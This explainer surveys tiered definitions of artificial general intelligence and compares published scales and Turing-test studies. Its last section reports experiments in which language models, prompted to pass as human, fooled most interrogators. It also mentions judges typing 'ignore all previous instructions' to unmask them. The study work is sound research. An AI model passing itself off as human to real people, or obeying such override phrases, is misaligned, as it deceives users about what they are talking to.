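# Defining AGI in tiers: conversation, computer use and physical work

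## What a tiered definition of AGI is, and why people use one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do a broad range of tasks about as well as people. Most people who use the term would accept that definition, but it leaves open which tasks and which people. Some mean a system that can hold a conversation. Others mean one that can do any job a person does at a desk with a laptop, and some also require a robot that can do physical tasks such as cooking dinner. A tiered definition separates these meanings into levels according to which tasks are in scope: conversation, computer use, or physical work as well.

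This three-way split is a pattern in tests, forecasting questions and company statements. No standards body issued it, and "conversational tier", "computer tier" and "physical tier" are convenient, unofficial labels.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper for a nanotechnology conference about the arms races that self-replicating factories and advanced AI might set off. Gubrud used the phrase for systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can apply general knowledge to a problem, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where human intelligence would otherwise be needed. The systems did not have to be conscious. The paper's examples of their uses include running a mine or a factory, piloting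 an airplane and planning a battle.

Gubrud's AGI has a very wide scope, though it's less clear that it needs a body of its own. He thought tales of robot soldiers had always lacked a general replacement for the human brain, and he seems to have worried less about the machinery it would control.

A few years later, the phrase was coined again independently. *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, says that he and fellow researcher Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates the book to 2005, while IBM dates it to 2007. The obvious alternative, "strong AI", made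 everyone else's systems sound weak, and the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a claim about machines having minds. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only afterwards.

The term AGI caught on as a complaint. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains that some researchers thought their field had strayed from its original goal by building machines for single tasks, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, and wanted to return to that goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative that divided colleagues into those doing meaningful work and those supposedly making no progress.

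### Generality, performance and autonomy

People who call a system AGI may be measuring its performance, generality and autonomy all at once. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) separates these measurements and builds a scale of levels from performance and generality.

Performance, or depth, is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. For writing English, the comparison is only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. A system can have a lot of one and little of the other. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, beats the world's top scientists at that task but does nothing else. The chatbots of 2023 would attempt almost any task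 a user could type, but Morris and colleagues rated them equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better on most of those tasks.

Autonomy is how much a system does without human direction or checking. It depends on the choices of designers and users as well as on the system's ability. Morris and colleagues describe levels of autonomy as "unlocked, but not determined by" progress in capability. They point out that even when fully self-driving cars are common, a learner or a driving enthusiast may have good reason to want a car with no automation.

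The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This sets conditions on autonomy ("highly autonomous"), performance ("outperform humans") and generality ("most economically valuable work"). A system could meet any two of these conditions without meeting the third.

The performance part also requires choosing which humans to compare against. *A Definition of AGI* uses a well-educated adult. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers hire specialists for most jobs, rather than randomly selected people. Outperforming the average adult at tax law is a low bar, because the average adult knows almost none.

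A tier describes only how general a system is. Someone who says a system has reached AGI "at the computer tier" still has to specify how well it does the work and how closely people supervise it.

### Words, a computer, a body

The simplest way to tell the tiers apart is to look at the channel through which a system acts.

A system at the conversational tier matches a person in text or spoken conversation, and it gets things done only by telling people things. For example, if a tenant reads out a confusing letter from the landlord and asks what it means and how to answer, the system can handle the whole task in conversation. Tests at this tier descend from the mathematician Alan Turing's "imitation game" of 1950, in which a judge exchanges text with an unseen partner and has to work out whether it is a human or a machine.

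At the computer tier, the system can do whatever a competent person can do with a computer and an internet connection. To book a family holiday, for example, it has to compare flights across several sites, check the dates against a shared calendar, type in the passport numbers, pay, and notice if the payment didn't go through. Giving good advice about booking holidays isn't enough. Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, proposed a test of roughly this kind in *How to test for artificial general intelligence* (2026). The test subject, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and the video-call program Zoom. A judge designs several days of work for the subject to do on that computer.

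The physical tier adds ordinary physical tasks, which the system does by controlling a robot. The usual example is making coffee in a stranger's house. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted in 2007 that nobody would ever build a robot that could do it. In 2012, Goertzel and colleagues turned his prediction into a test in which the robot has to find the coffee machine, figure out the buttons and find the coffee in the cabinet.

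Each tier has a wider scope than the last. The computer tier includes most conversation, because computers carry email and video calls, and the physical tier includes both. Abilities may not have to arrive in that order, and earlier attempts to rank them came out differently. *What is AGI?*, published in 2013 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, listed four tests in apparent order of difficulty, with a physical task second: holding a conversation, making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen (the coffee test), enrolling at a university as a robot and earning a degree, and automating economically important jobs.

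More recent definitions are closer to the tiers. A 2025 forum post, *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, reserves "strong AGI" for a system that can do everything the average person can do on a computer. "Weak AGI" has human-level reasoning but may lack things like long-term memory. The AI evaluation group METR sets a similar limit in its 2025 briefing *AGI*, which uses the term for AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on projects that last for months. The briefing describes general-purpose robots as something AGI might lead to later. The two definitions cover roughly the same tier but require very different levels of performance, so a system that matched the average office worker at a keyboard could still fall far short of METR's definition.

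### How the definition narrowed

The founders of AI saw no need for tiers because they expected to achieve all of them. Mitchell (2024), writing in Science, quotes the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicting in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 1970, Life magazine quoted another pioneer, Marvin Minsky, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky's machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. These abilities span all three tiers. Reading Shakespeare and telling a joke require only words, office politics now happens partly on a computer, and greasing a car and having a fight require a body.

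According to Mitchell, people then narrowed the definition of AGI to "cognitive tasks" alone, after winning at chess and answering search queries proved much easier than building a robot to fold laundry or fix the plumbing. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind, describes AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Mitchell told Scientific American that the definition later narrowed again, to what a person could do sitting at a computer connected to the internet. She dislikes the result. In an interview for Science Friday's *‘Artificial General Intelligence’ Is Apparently Coming. What Is It?* (2025), she predicted that people would try to redefine AGI "into existence" by picking a definition to fit whatever they had already built.

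This account seems right about the field's ambitions but a bit too neat as a history of the term AGI. Simon and Minsky were talking about AI, decades before anyone used the term AGI. The definition that Morris and colleagues credit to Legg and Goertzel, citing writings from 2008 and 2014, was already limited to cognitive tasks, but in 2012 Goertzel also proposed tests that need a robot. OpenAI's one-line definition doesn't mention bodies. Mitchell takes the word "most" in it to exclude work that needs physical intelligence, and Morris and colleagues lean the same way because OpenAI shut its robotics research division in 2021, but both are inferring what the company meant. The wide and narrow meanings have coexisted for much of the term's life, and the narrow one has become more common.

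Mitchell attributes the retreat to Moravec's paradox. In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. For a robot playing chess against a grandmaster, choosing the winning move is easier than moving the piece across the board. Moravec's explanation was that the sensory and motor regions of the brain encode a billion years of evolutionary experience of surviving in the world, so people see and walk without noticing how difficult it is. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. In Moravec's view, it feels hard because humans haven't mastered it yet, and it may not be especially hard in itself.

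People now state Moravec's paradox more loosely than they once did. *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* distinguishes the claim that perception and movement need enormous amounts of computing power and reasoning needs much less from the current version, that whatever is hard for people is easy for computers and vice versa.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox is neither true nor useful. He argues in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has tested it. To do so, researchers would have to score a sample of tasks by how hard they are for people and for machines, then plot one score against the other. Instead, they discuss tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, such as playing soccer or searching the web. They ignore the countless tasks that are easy for both, like tic-tac-toe, or hard for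 both, like predicting stock prices. Omitting those tasks is bound to produce a negative correlation. Narayanan also recalls that computer vision was a favorite example of the paradox until deep learning produced a breakthrough around 2012, after which people stopped mentioning it.

This is a good objection to using the paradox as a forecasting rule. It weakens Mitchell's history less, because that history only requires that researchers saw robots lagging and narrowed their definitions in response. But it is also a reason for caution in ranking the tiers. Physical work is the top tier because robotics has lagged until now, and robotics could improve suddenly, as computer vision did in 2012.

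### Why a single threshold causes confusion

For years the differences between definitions of AGI hardly mattered. Toner, an AI policy researcher writing in 2026, compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud. In the early 2000s, every existing system was so far from the cloud that pointing in its general direction was good enough. If AI's abilities had then risen evenly, from mouse to chimp to human level, machines might have met all the definitions at about the same time. But they have risen very unevenly, and Toner thinks the best systems are now inside the cloud, meeting some people's definitions and falling well short of others'. One person uses "AGI" to mean OpenAI's o3 model with tools, another to mean an AI that could run civilization without humans, and a third to mean a machine that works exactly like a human brain, including being conscious.

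Toner would drop the term "AGI" and name concrete milestones instead. Tiers are a milder fix because they keep the term but require the speaker to say which tasks it covers. They can't help with the third person in the example, because consciousness isn't a task.

Tiered definitions do help with much of the public argument about AGI. A 2026 comment in *Nature* by the academics Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks concluded that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent machines already exist, according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* The writer Robin Sloan agrees that AGI is here, but grants in *Winter Garden* that the big models can't act in the physical world and still struggle with plenty of purely symbolic tasks. Someone holding out for Minsky's list could accept that whole description and the test results behind it. Both would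 expect the model to be able to explain how to grease a car but not to do it. Sloan would still call the model AGI and the other person wouldn't, and no further testing of it could settle their disagreement.

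## How published scales divide AGI into levels

Researchers and companies have published several scales for measuring progress toward AGI. Many have numbered levels, but the levels measure different things. A level 3 system on DeepMind's scale performs at least as well as 90% of skilled adults, while a level 3 system on OpenAI's can work for several days on a user's behalf. Only the oldest of these scales is based on the difference between using language and having a body, and its author was mainly interested in whether machines could have minds.

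### Pen pals and robots

In *Minds, Machines and Turing*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2001) ranked tests like Turing's by how much of a person the machine has to reproduce.

The lowest level, t1 (the small t stands for "toy"), covers any system that reproduces a fragment of human ability, such as a chess program. Harnad placed all the research of the time at this level. T2 is the ordinary Turing test, which he calls the "pen-pal" test, in which the machine receives and produces only words. T3 is the robotic test, in which the machine must also deal with objects, people and events as a person would. At T4, its internal workings must also function like ours, though they can be synthetic. A T5 machine is physically identical to a human being, down to the molecules.

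T2 is hard to pass because the machine must be able to correspond with many people, for a lifetime if need be. Harnad considers it scientifically meaningless to fool 70% of people once.

He gives two reasons for going on to T3. People can do much more than exchange words, so a test of words alone leaves out most of what it is supposed to compare. Even a pen pal might enclose a photo, or a small blue object, and ask what the other person thinks of it. A computer without senses would be stuck. (A modern chatbot that accepts images could manage the photo, though not the object.)

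The other reason is Searle's Chinese Room argument. Suppose a program passes T2 in Chinese, and Searle, who knows no Chinese, carries out its steps by hand. He would produce perfect replies without understanding any of them, so running the program can't be enough for understanding. The argument works only if a person following the program can do everything the machine does. A person can't do the work of a camera or a motor that way, so the argument doesn't apply to a robot. Harnad also thinks words get their meaning from interaction with the things they refer to, which a robot has and a text program lacks.

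He considers the levels above T3 unnecessary. He argues that if you learned a friend of 40 years was man-made, you wouldn't want to take away their civil rights because they had the wrong kind of blood.

Harnad's T2 and T3 correspond fairly well to the conversational and physical tiers, but his scale has no level between them for computer use. He also requires a machine to be indistinguishable from a person, which is a different standard from being useful. Because T3 includes everything in T2, a robot that can't hold a conversation fails T3 however well it handles objects.

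### Percentiles of skilled adults

Morris and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, compared nine earlier definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them. A definition should describe what a system can do rather than how it does it, so the system needn't think like a person or be conscious. It should include both generality and performance. It should cover cognitive tasks and metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, without requiring physical tasks. It should depend on what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, since legal or ethical objections might keep a capable system out of use. The tests should resemble real tasks that people value, even if these are harder to score. Finally, the definition should mark stages of progress toward AGI, similar to the standard levels of driving automation.

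The resulting scale has six levels of performance, each with a narrow and a general version. The examples date from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
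| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold | None (this would be artificial superintelligence) |

A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks. The chatbots of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but Emerging at mathematics and getting facts right, so they rated as Emerging AGI overall.

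Morris and colleagues decline to say what percentage of tasks counts as "most". They expect it to be very high but probably not 100%, because people have gaps too and still count as generally intelligent. They also didn't write a benchmark, so until people agree on a list of tasks, a claim that a system has reached level 2 or 3 is a matter of judgment. It's easier to show that a system falls short of a level, which only takes finding some tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

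The scale is still useful for comparing other people's definitions of AGI, which require very different levels of performance. Morris and colleagues assign level 1 to the view that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI, level 2 to Legg's early definition, and level 4 to the definition in OpenAI's charter.

Autonomy has its own scale, also from 0 to 5. At level 0 a person does everything. At level 1 the AI is a tool for minor subtasks, and at level 2 it is a consultant that does substantial work when somebody asks. At level 3 it is an equal collaborator. At level 4 it is an expert that leads the work while a person gives guidance, and at level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent. Morris and colleagues thought an Emerging AGI could already serve as a consultant, but that full agents would probably need Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. Their standard for level 5 is high because the agent must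 act as people want without continuous oversight and know when to consult them, which is much more than running unattended.

These levels don't separate conversation from computer use. The "general" column covers a "wide range of non-physical tasks", which includes both giving advice about a holiday and booking one. Physical ability adds to a system's generality, but no level requires it. A robot that could do every household chore but no office work would be hard to place anywhere except the narrow column.

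### Chatbots, agents and organizations

OpenAI's scale comes closer to separating talking from acting. The company presented it to employees on July 9, 2024, and it became public two days later, according to the news site PYMNTS. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* describes the five levels roughly as follows:

1. Chatbots converse in ordinary language.
2. Reasoners do basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools to hand.
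3. Agents spend several days taking actions on a user's behalf.
4. Innovators come up with new innovations.
5. Organizations do the work of an entire organization.

OpenAI's executives put the company at level 1 and close to level 2. They considered the scale a work in progress and planned to ask employees, investors and the board for feedback.

The wording of the definitions varies, which affects what counts as reaching a level. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) quotes an OpenAI document that defines Innovators as AI that can "aid in invention". That would include finding the right paper for a chemist, which is far short of inventing a new catalyst. The same document defines Agents as "systems that can take actions", without mentioning that they act over several days.

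The scale seems to measure something different at each level. Level 1 describes a channel of communication, level 2 a standard of performance, level 3 autonomy and stamina, level 4 a kind of result, and level 5 an amount of work. There is therefore little reason to expect systems to reach the levels in order. For example, many people work unsupervised for days without doctorate-level problem-solving, and a family restaurant does the work of an organization without inventing anything.

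The scale also never mentions AGI. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asks whether OpenAI would announce AGI at level 5, level 4, or a level 6 not yet on the list. The Decoder, an AI news site, matches level 5 to the charter's "most economically valuable work". This interpretation is reasonable, but the levels as reported don't confirm it.

Level 1 is close to the conversational tier, and level 3 is close to the computer-use tier. No level explicitly includes robots, though level 5 may include them by implication, since it covers the work of an organization and some organizations, such as trucking companies, need physical work like loading trucks.

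### Generality by degrees

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) objects to the narrow/general split in DeepMind's scale. It argues that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasting a system's impact requires knowing the degree. A program that plays every board game is more general than one that plays only Go, but DeepMind's scale would class both as narrow.

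Their scale starts at G.0, for a system that can't do a task in any domain, and has five grades above it:

- **G.1:** one specific task, such as a single game
- **G.2:** a set of closely related tasks, such as board games
- **G.3:** several domains that need different cognitive abilities, such as language, logic and creative work
- **G.4:** the majority of human cognitive domains
- **G.5:** the entire range of human cognitive tasks

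This is finer than two columns, but the top grades have the same gap as DeepMind's scale. Without a list of human cognitive domains, nobody can count a majority of them. G.4 and G.5 also mention only cognitive tasks, so greater physical skill doesn't raise a system's grade at the top of the scale.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale takes physical action into account. It grades efficacy, which they define as how much a system can affect its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter. The grade runs from E.0 to E.5 and depends on the system's degree of control and which of three environments it acts in. In a simulated environment, such as a game, someone can usually reset whatever happens. In a mediated environment, the system affects the real world only through people who act on its output. In a physical environment, it handles real objects directly. A system with limited control gets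 E.1 in a simulated environment, E.2 in a mediated one and E.3 in a physical one. A system that can only observe gets E.0 in all three, and one with comprehensive control of a physical environment gets E.5.

Conversation and physical work seem to match these environments, since a chatbot acts through people and a robot acts on objects. Computer use doesn't fit any of them, because an agent that pays a bill online changes something outside any simulation without a human intermediary or a robot arm.

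Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ran into this difficulty when they graded Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. They say it acts mainly in a mediated environment but can also affect the world more directly by operating a computer. They gave it E.3, compared with E.2 for ChatGPT-3.5, which could only chat. Claude also rated higher for autonomy and for the complexity of the goals it could pursue, but both got G.3 for generality. On this scale, giving a chatbot a computer makes it more powerful but not more general, whereas in a tiered definition, using a computer widens its scope.

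A self-driving Waymo car got G.2 for generality, because driving is a set of related tasks, and E.4 for efficacy. It was less general than either language model but affected the world more.

### Minimal and full AGI

Legg, who co-wrote the 2023 DeepMind scale, described a simpler one in a December 2025 interview on Google DeepMind's podcast, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*. According to The Decoder's summary, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. Artificial superintelligence is the level above full AGI.

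The scale moves from what most people can do to what anyone has ever been able to do, so performance and generality rise together. Minimal AGI may be easier to reach than DeepMind's Competent AGI, which has to match the median *skilled* adult on most cognitive tasks. For preparing a company's accounts, the comparison is with someone who knows how to do it. Most people have never prepared a company's accounts, so a minimal AGI could presumably do without that skill.

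Legg proposes a severe test for what may be a modest definition. The system must first pass a suite covering all typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people then search for weaknesses, with full access to every detail of the system, and it qualifies only if they find none after months of trying. That suggests a stricter rule than the "very high percentage" of Morris and colleagues, because failing one ordinary task would disqualify the system.

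All three of Legg's stages concern cognition. They don't distinguish a system that talks from one that uses a computer, though the word "agent" suggests that a system that only talks wouldn't qualify.

### Profiles of abilities

Legg's test would need a list of the cognitive tasks that people typically do. Two projects have tried to create one using psychology, and both produce a profile of strengths and weaknesses rather than a level.

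*A Definition of AGI* starts from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model that psychologists derived from about a century of human ability tests. It adapts the theory into ten domains, each worth 10 points, and splits those points among narrower abilities. Arithmetic, for example, is worth 2 of the 10 points for mathematics. The points add up to an "AGI score", and 100% means AGI.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
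|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The results cover only these two models, so they are out of date as of late 2026. The zeros for memory storage mean that neither model could learn something one day and reliably recall it another. For retrieval, both got 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas and associations quickly, but none of the 4 points for accuracy, because they often made things up.

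Adding the points together is the weakest part of the method. *A Definition of AGI* compares a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its worst component, but a sum lets good components make up for bad ones. A system with no long-term memory, which the paper likens to amnesia, could still score 90%, so the paper recommends publishing the whole profile beside the total. The equal weights are also a choice, since the theory gives no reason to make musical rhythm and reading speed worth a point each. People grade the tasks by hand, so two graders could reasonably give different scores.

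*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a DeepMind taxonomy of ten faculties, with no total score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing outputs such as speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

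Evaluators first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, using private questions that it can't have seen in training. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. Finally, they work out what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty.

Burnell and colleagues don't name a score at which a system becomes AGI. They say a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. If a system lags behind people on even one faculty, it can't match the generality of human intelligence. An excellent memory therefore can't make up for poor reasoning, as it could if the scores were added together.

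So far the method is mostly theoretical. The published profiles describe hypothetical systems, and few good tests exist for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), a post on Google's blog, announced a hackathon to build the missing tests.

### Where motor skills went

*A Definition of AGI* leaves out motor skills and touch because it is meant to measure a system's mind rather than the quality of its sensors and actuators. The theory of human intelligence it adapts includes both. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the definition's ten domains with a standard list of sixteen human abilities. The ten domains leave out abilities including smell, touch, kinesthetic ability, and the speed and skill of physical movement.

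A few test items in *A Definition of AGI* still relate to physical movement. One point out of 100 is for "pointer fluency", and the sample task is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got zero. A sample visual reasoning question asks which path a zipper should follow to close a suitcase, which tests whether a system understands the movement but doesn't require it to perform one. Physical work comes under a separate category, "Replacement AI", meaning AI that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. The paper says explicitly that this category includes physical tasks and that AGI doesn't.

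Burnell and colleagues include motor control among the abilities they expect a generally intelligent system to show. Their "generation" faculty covers text, speech, internal thought and actions, and the actions include controlling a body, robot or computer and using tools. This looks like a change of mind at DeepMind, since Legg and two of the other authors also worked on the 2023 scale, where they said physical tasks shouldn't be a requirement.

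Including motor control in the taxonomy may not make much practical difference. Each faculty gets one overall score, and the simplest way to calculate it is to combine the results of all the tasks in that faculty. A system with no motor control could then compensate by writing and clicking well. The taxonomy also mentions touch and smell as useful for cooking and manufacturing, but doesn't yet cover them in detail.

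In these schemes, the "generation" faculty comes closest to naming all three tiers. It lists speech and text, computer control and motor control, but does not rank them. None of the schemes uses conversation, computer use and robot control as successive levels of AGI, so the three-way split remains a pattern in how people use the term.

### Three systems on every scale

Three imaginary systems show how much the choice of scale matters. A chatbot discusses almost any subject in text somewhat better than an untrained person, but has no tools. A bookkeeping agent operates accounting software and a bank's website for days at a time. It does the books as well as the median professional but can't do much else. A warehouse robot finds, picks and packs goods better than nine in ten human workers and works whole shifts alone, but it can't understand or produce language.

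The placements below follow the published wording of each scale. Several are debatable.

| Scale | Chatbot | Bookkeeping agent | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harnad | T2 if it could correspond for a lifetime, otherwise t1 | t1 | t1 |
| Morris and colleagues, performance and generality | Level 1, Emerging AGI | Level 2, Competent Narrow AI | Level 3, Expert Narrow AI |
| Morris and colleagues, autonomy | Level 2, consultant | Level 4, expert, if an accountant gives it guidance | Level 5, agent, if it knows when to call for help |
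| OpenAI | Level 1, or 2 if it reasons well enough | Level 3 | Fits the wording of level 3 but fails level 1 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, generality | G.3 | G.2 | G.2 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, efficacy | E.2 | E.3 | E.3 |
| Legg | Below minimal AGI | Below minimal AGI | Below minimal AGI |
| *A Definition of AGI* | At most 72% | Low | Close to 0% |
| Burnell and colleagues | Strong on text, no computer or motor control | Strong on computer control, weak on most faculties | Strong on motor control, weak on most faculties |

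The 72% is the most that a text-only system can score. It loses all 20 points for vision and hearing, and 8 of the 10 for working memory, because those points involve images or sound. The robot scores almost nothing, partly because it couldn't understand the instructions for most of the tests.

Which of the three systems is closest to AGI depends on the scale. On Harnad's hierarchy it is the chatbot, because only the chatbot has any chance of leaving the bottom level. The robot's body doesn't help it there, because it would also have to pass the pen-pal test. On OpenAI's scale, the bookkeeping agent ranks highest. On DeepMind's scale, the robot has the highest performance level, but only the chatbot would count as any kind of AGI. Legg would presumably say that none of them is close.

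Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale gives the agent and the robot the same grades for generality and efficacy, though neither could do the other's work. Both get E.3 for efficacy, the agent for moderate control in a mediated environment and the robot for limited control in a physical one. You have to look at the environment as well as the grade to tell the two systems apart.

The bookkeeping agent is also less realistic than the other two. A real one would probably run on a general-purpose language model and might also be able to discuss Napoleon. If so, it would get G.3, as Claude with tools did, and score much higher on *A Definition of AGI*.

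The warehouse's owner could connect all three, so that the chatbot takes a customer's order, passes the billing to the agent and sends the robot to the shelf. Burnell and colleagues would test them as one system, including its tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and the parts may not be separable. The combined system would have a better profile than any of its parts, even though no part had learned anything. Burnell and colleagues admit this is awkward, like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. *A Definition of AGI* is stricter, and treats a search engine attached to a model as a workaround that can hide the model's unreliable memory.

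## Human-like conversation as the first tier

To check whether a system has reached the conversational tier, testers usually have a judge talk to it and try to tell it from a human. The testers make several choices that can turn an easy test into a very hard one.

A chatbot might get through a four-question Turing test on charm, but in a two-hour test it also has to keep what it says about itself consistent. Specialists in language models will ask it very different questions from bored volunteers. Organizers can also make the test "adversarial". Manifold's *AGI When?*, a prediction-market question, uses a definition from the forecasting site Metaculus, under which the judges do their best to expose the AI and the human participants do their best to show that they are human. In speech or video, the system also has to get its timing and tone right, and video adds facial expressions.

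The number of parties also matters. In a two-party test, the judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is a person. In a three-party test, the judge talks to a person and a machine at once and decides which one is the person.

### Turing's game and the two-hour version

In the first version of Turing's game, a man and a woman hide from an interrogator, who sends them written questions and has to work out which is the woman, while the man pretends to be her. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that the five minutes and 70% people often quote as the pass mark belong to a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000.

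That confusion helped a chatbot called Eugene Goostman make headlines in 2014, when it fooled about a third of its judges in five-minute chats. According to the Daily Dot, the inventor Ray Kurzweil objected that naive judges are easy to fool in so short a time.

Kurzweil made a bet on his own version of the Turing test. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor predicted that no machine would pass the test by 2029, and Kurzweil took the other side. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

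*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) describes trials in which three judges each interview four candidates by text: one computer and three people whom the judges don't know. Each interview lasts two hours, so a trial takes 24 hours of interviewing. Candidates may invent their life stories. A three-person committee picks the judges. Each side of the wager has one member on the committee, and those two agree on the third.

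To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. The ranking requirement stops a machine from passing just because lenient judges call everybody human.

Three judges is a small number, though. If each had a one-in-three chance of taking the machine for a person, at least two would do so about a quarter of the time. The ranking and the requirement for at least three trials make a lucky pass less likely, but the published rules don't say what happens if the trials give different results.

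### Jones and Bergen's three-party test

The best evidence that a machine has passed any version of the Turing test comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; preprint 2025). In an earlier two-party experiment, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, though they took actual people for human more often. The three-party version is harder because the judge can compare the machine with a real person, and in previous studies judges had picked out older language models more than 90% of the time.

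Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator had a split screen with a chat on each side and up to five minutes to decide. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages.

The language models received one of two prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. The persona prompt also told it to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. The table shows how often interrogators picked each system over the real person, so random guessing would produce 50%.

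| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA's score shows that the interrogators weren't just guessing, since they could spot a weak machine. They couldn't reliably spot either model when it was given the persona prompt, and Jones and Bergen conclude that both models pass.

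Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, which suggests that they could detect a difference between the model and a person but misinterpreted it. Reversing every verdict would have made them right nearly three times out of four. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and AI systems behave, and the model fitted their idea of a person better than the real people did. They add that the human witnesses might have done just as well if somebody had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old.

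Most interrogators didn't test the witness very hard. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate interrogators typed something bizarre or tried a trick, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions.

The five-minute limit was an obvious weakness, so Jones and Bergen ran the test again with 205 new Prolific participants and a fixed 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. Even with three times as long, interrogators mistook GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time, compared with 56% for LLaMa and 17% for ELIZA. Jones and Bergen still want tests that last an hour or more, with expert judges and rewards for correct answers.

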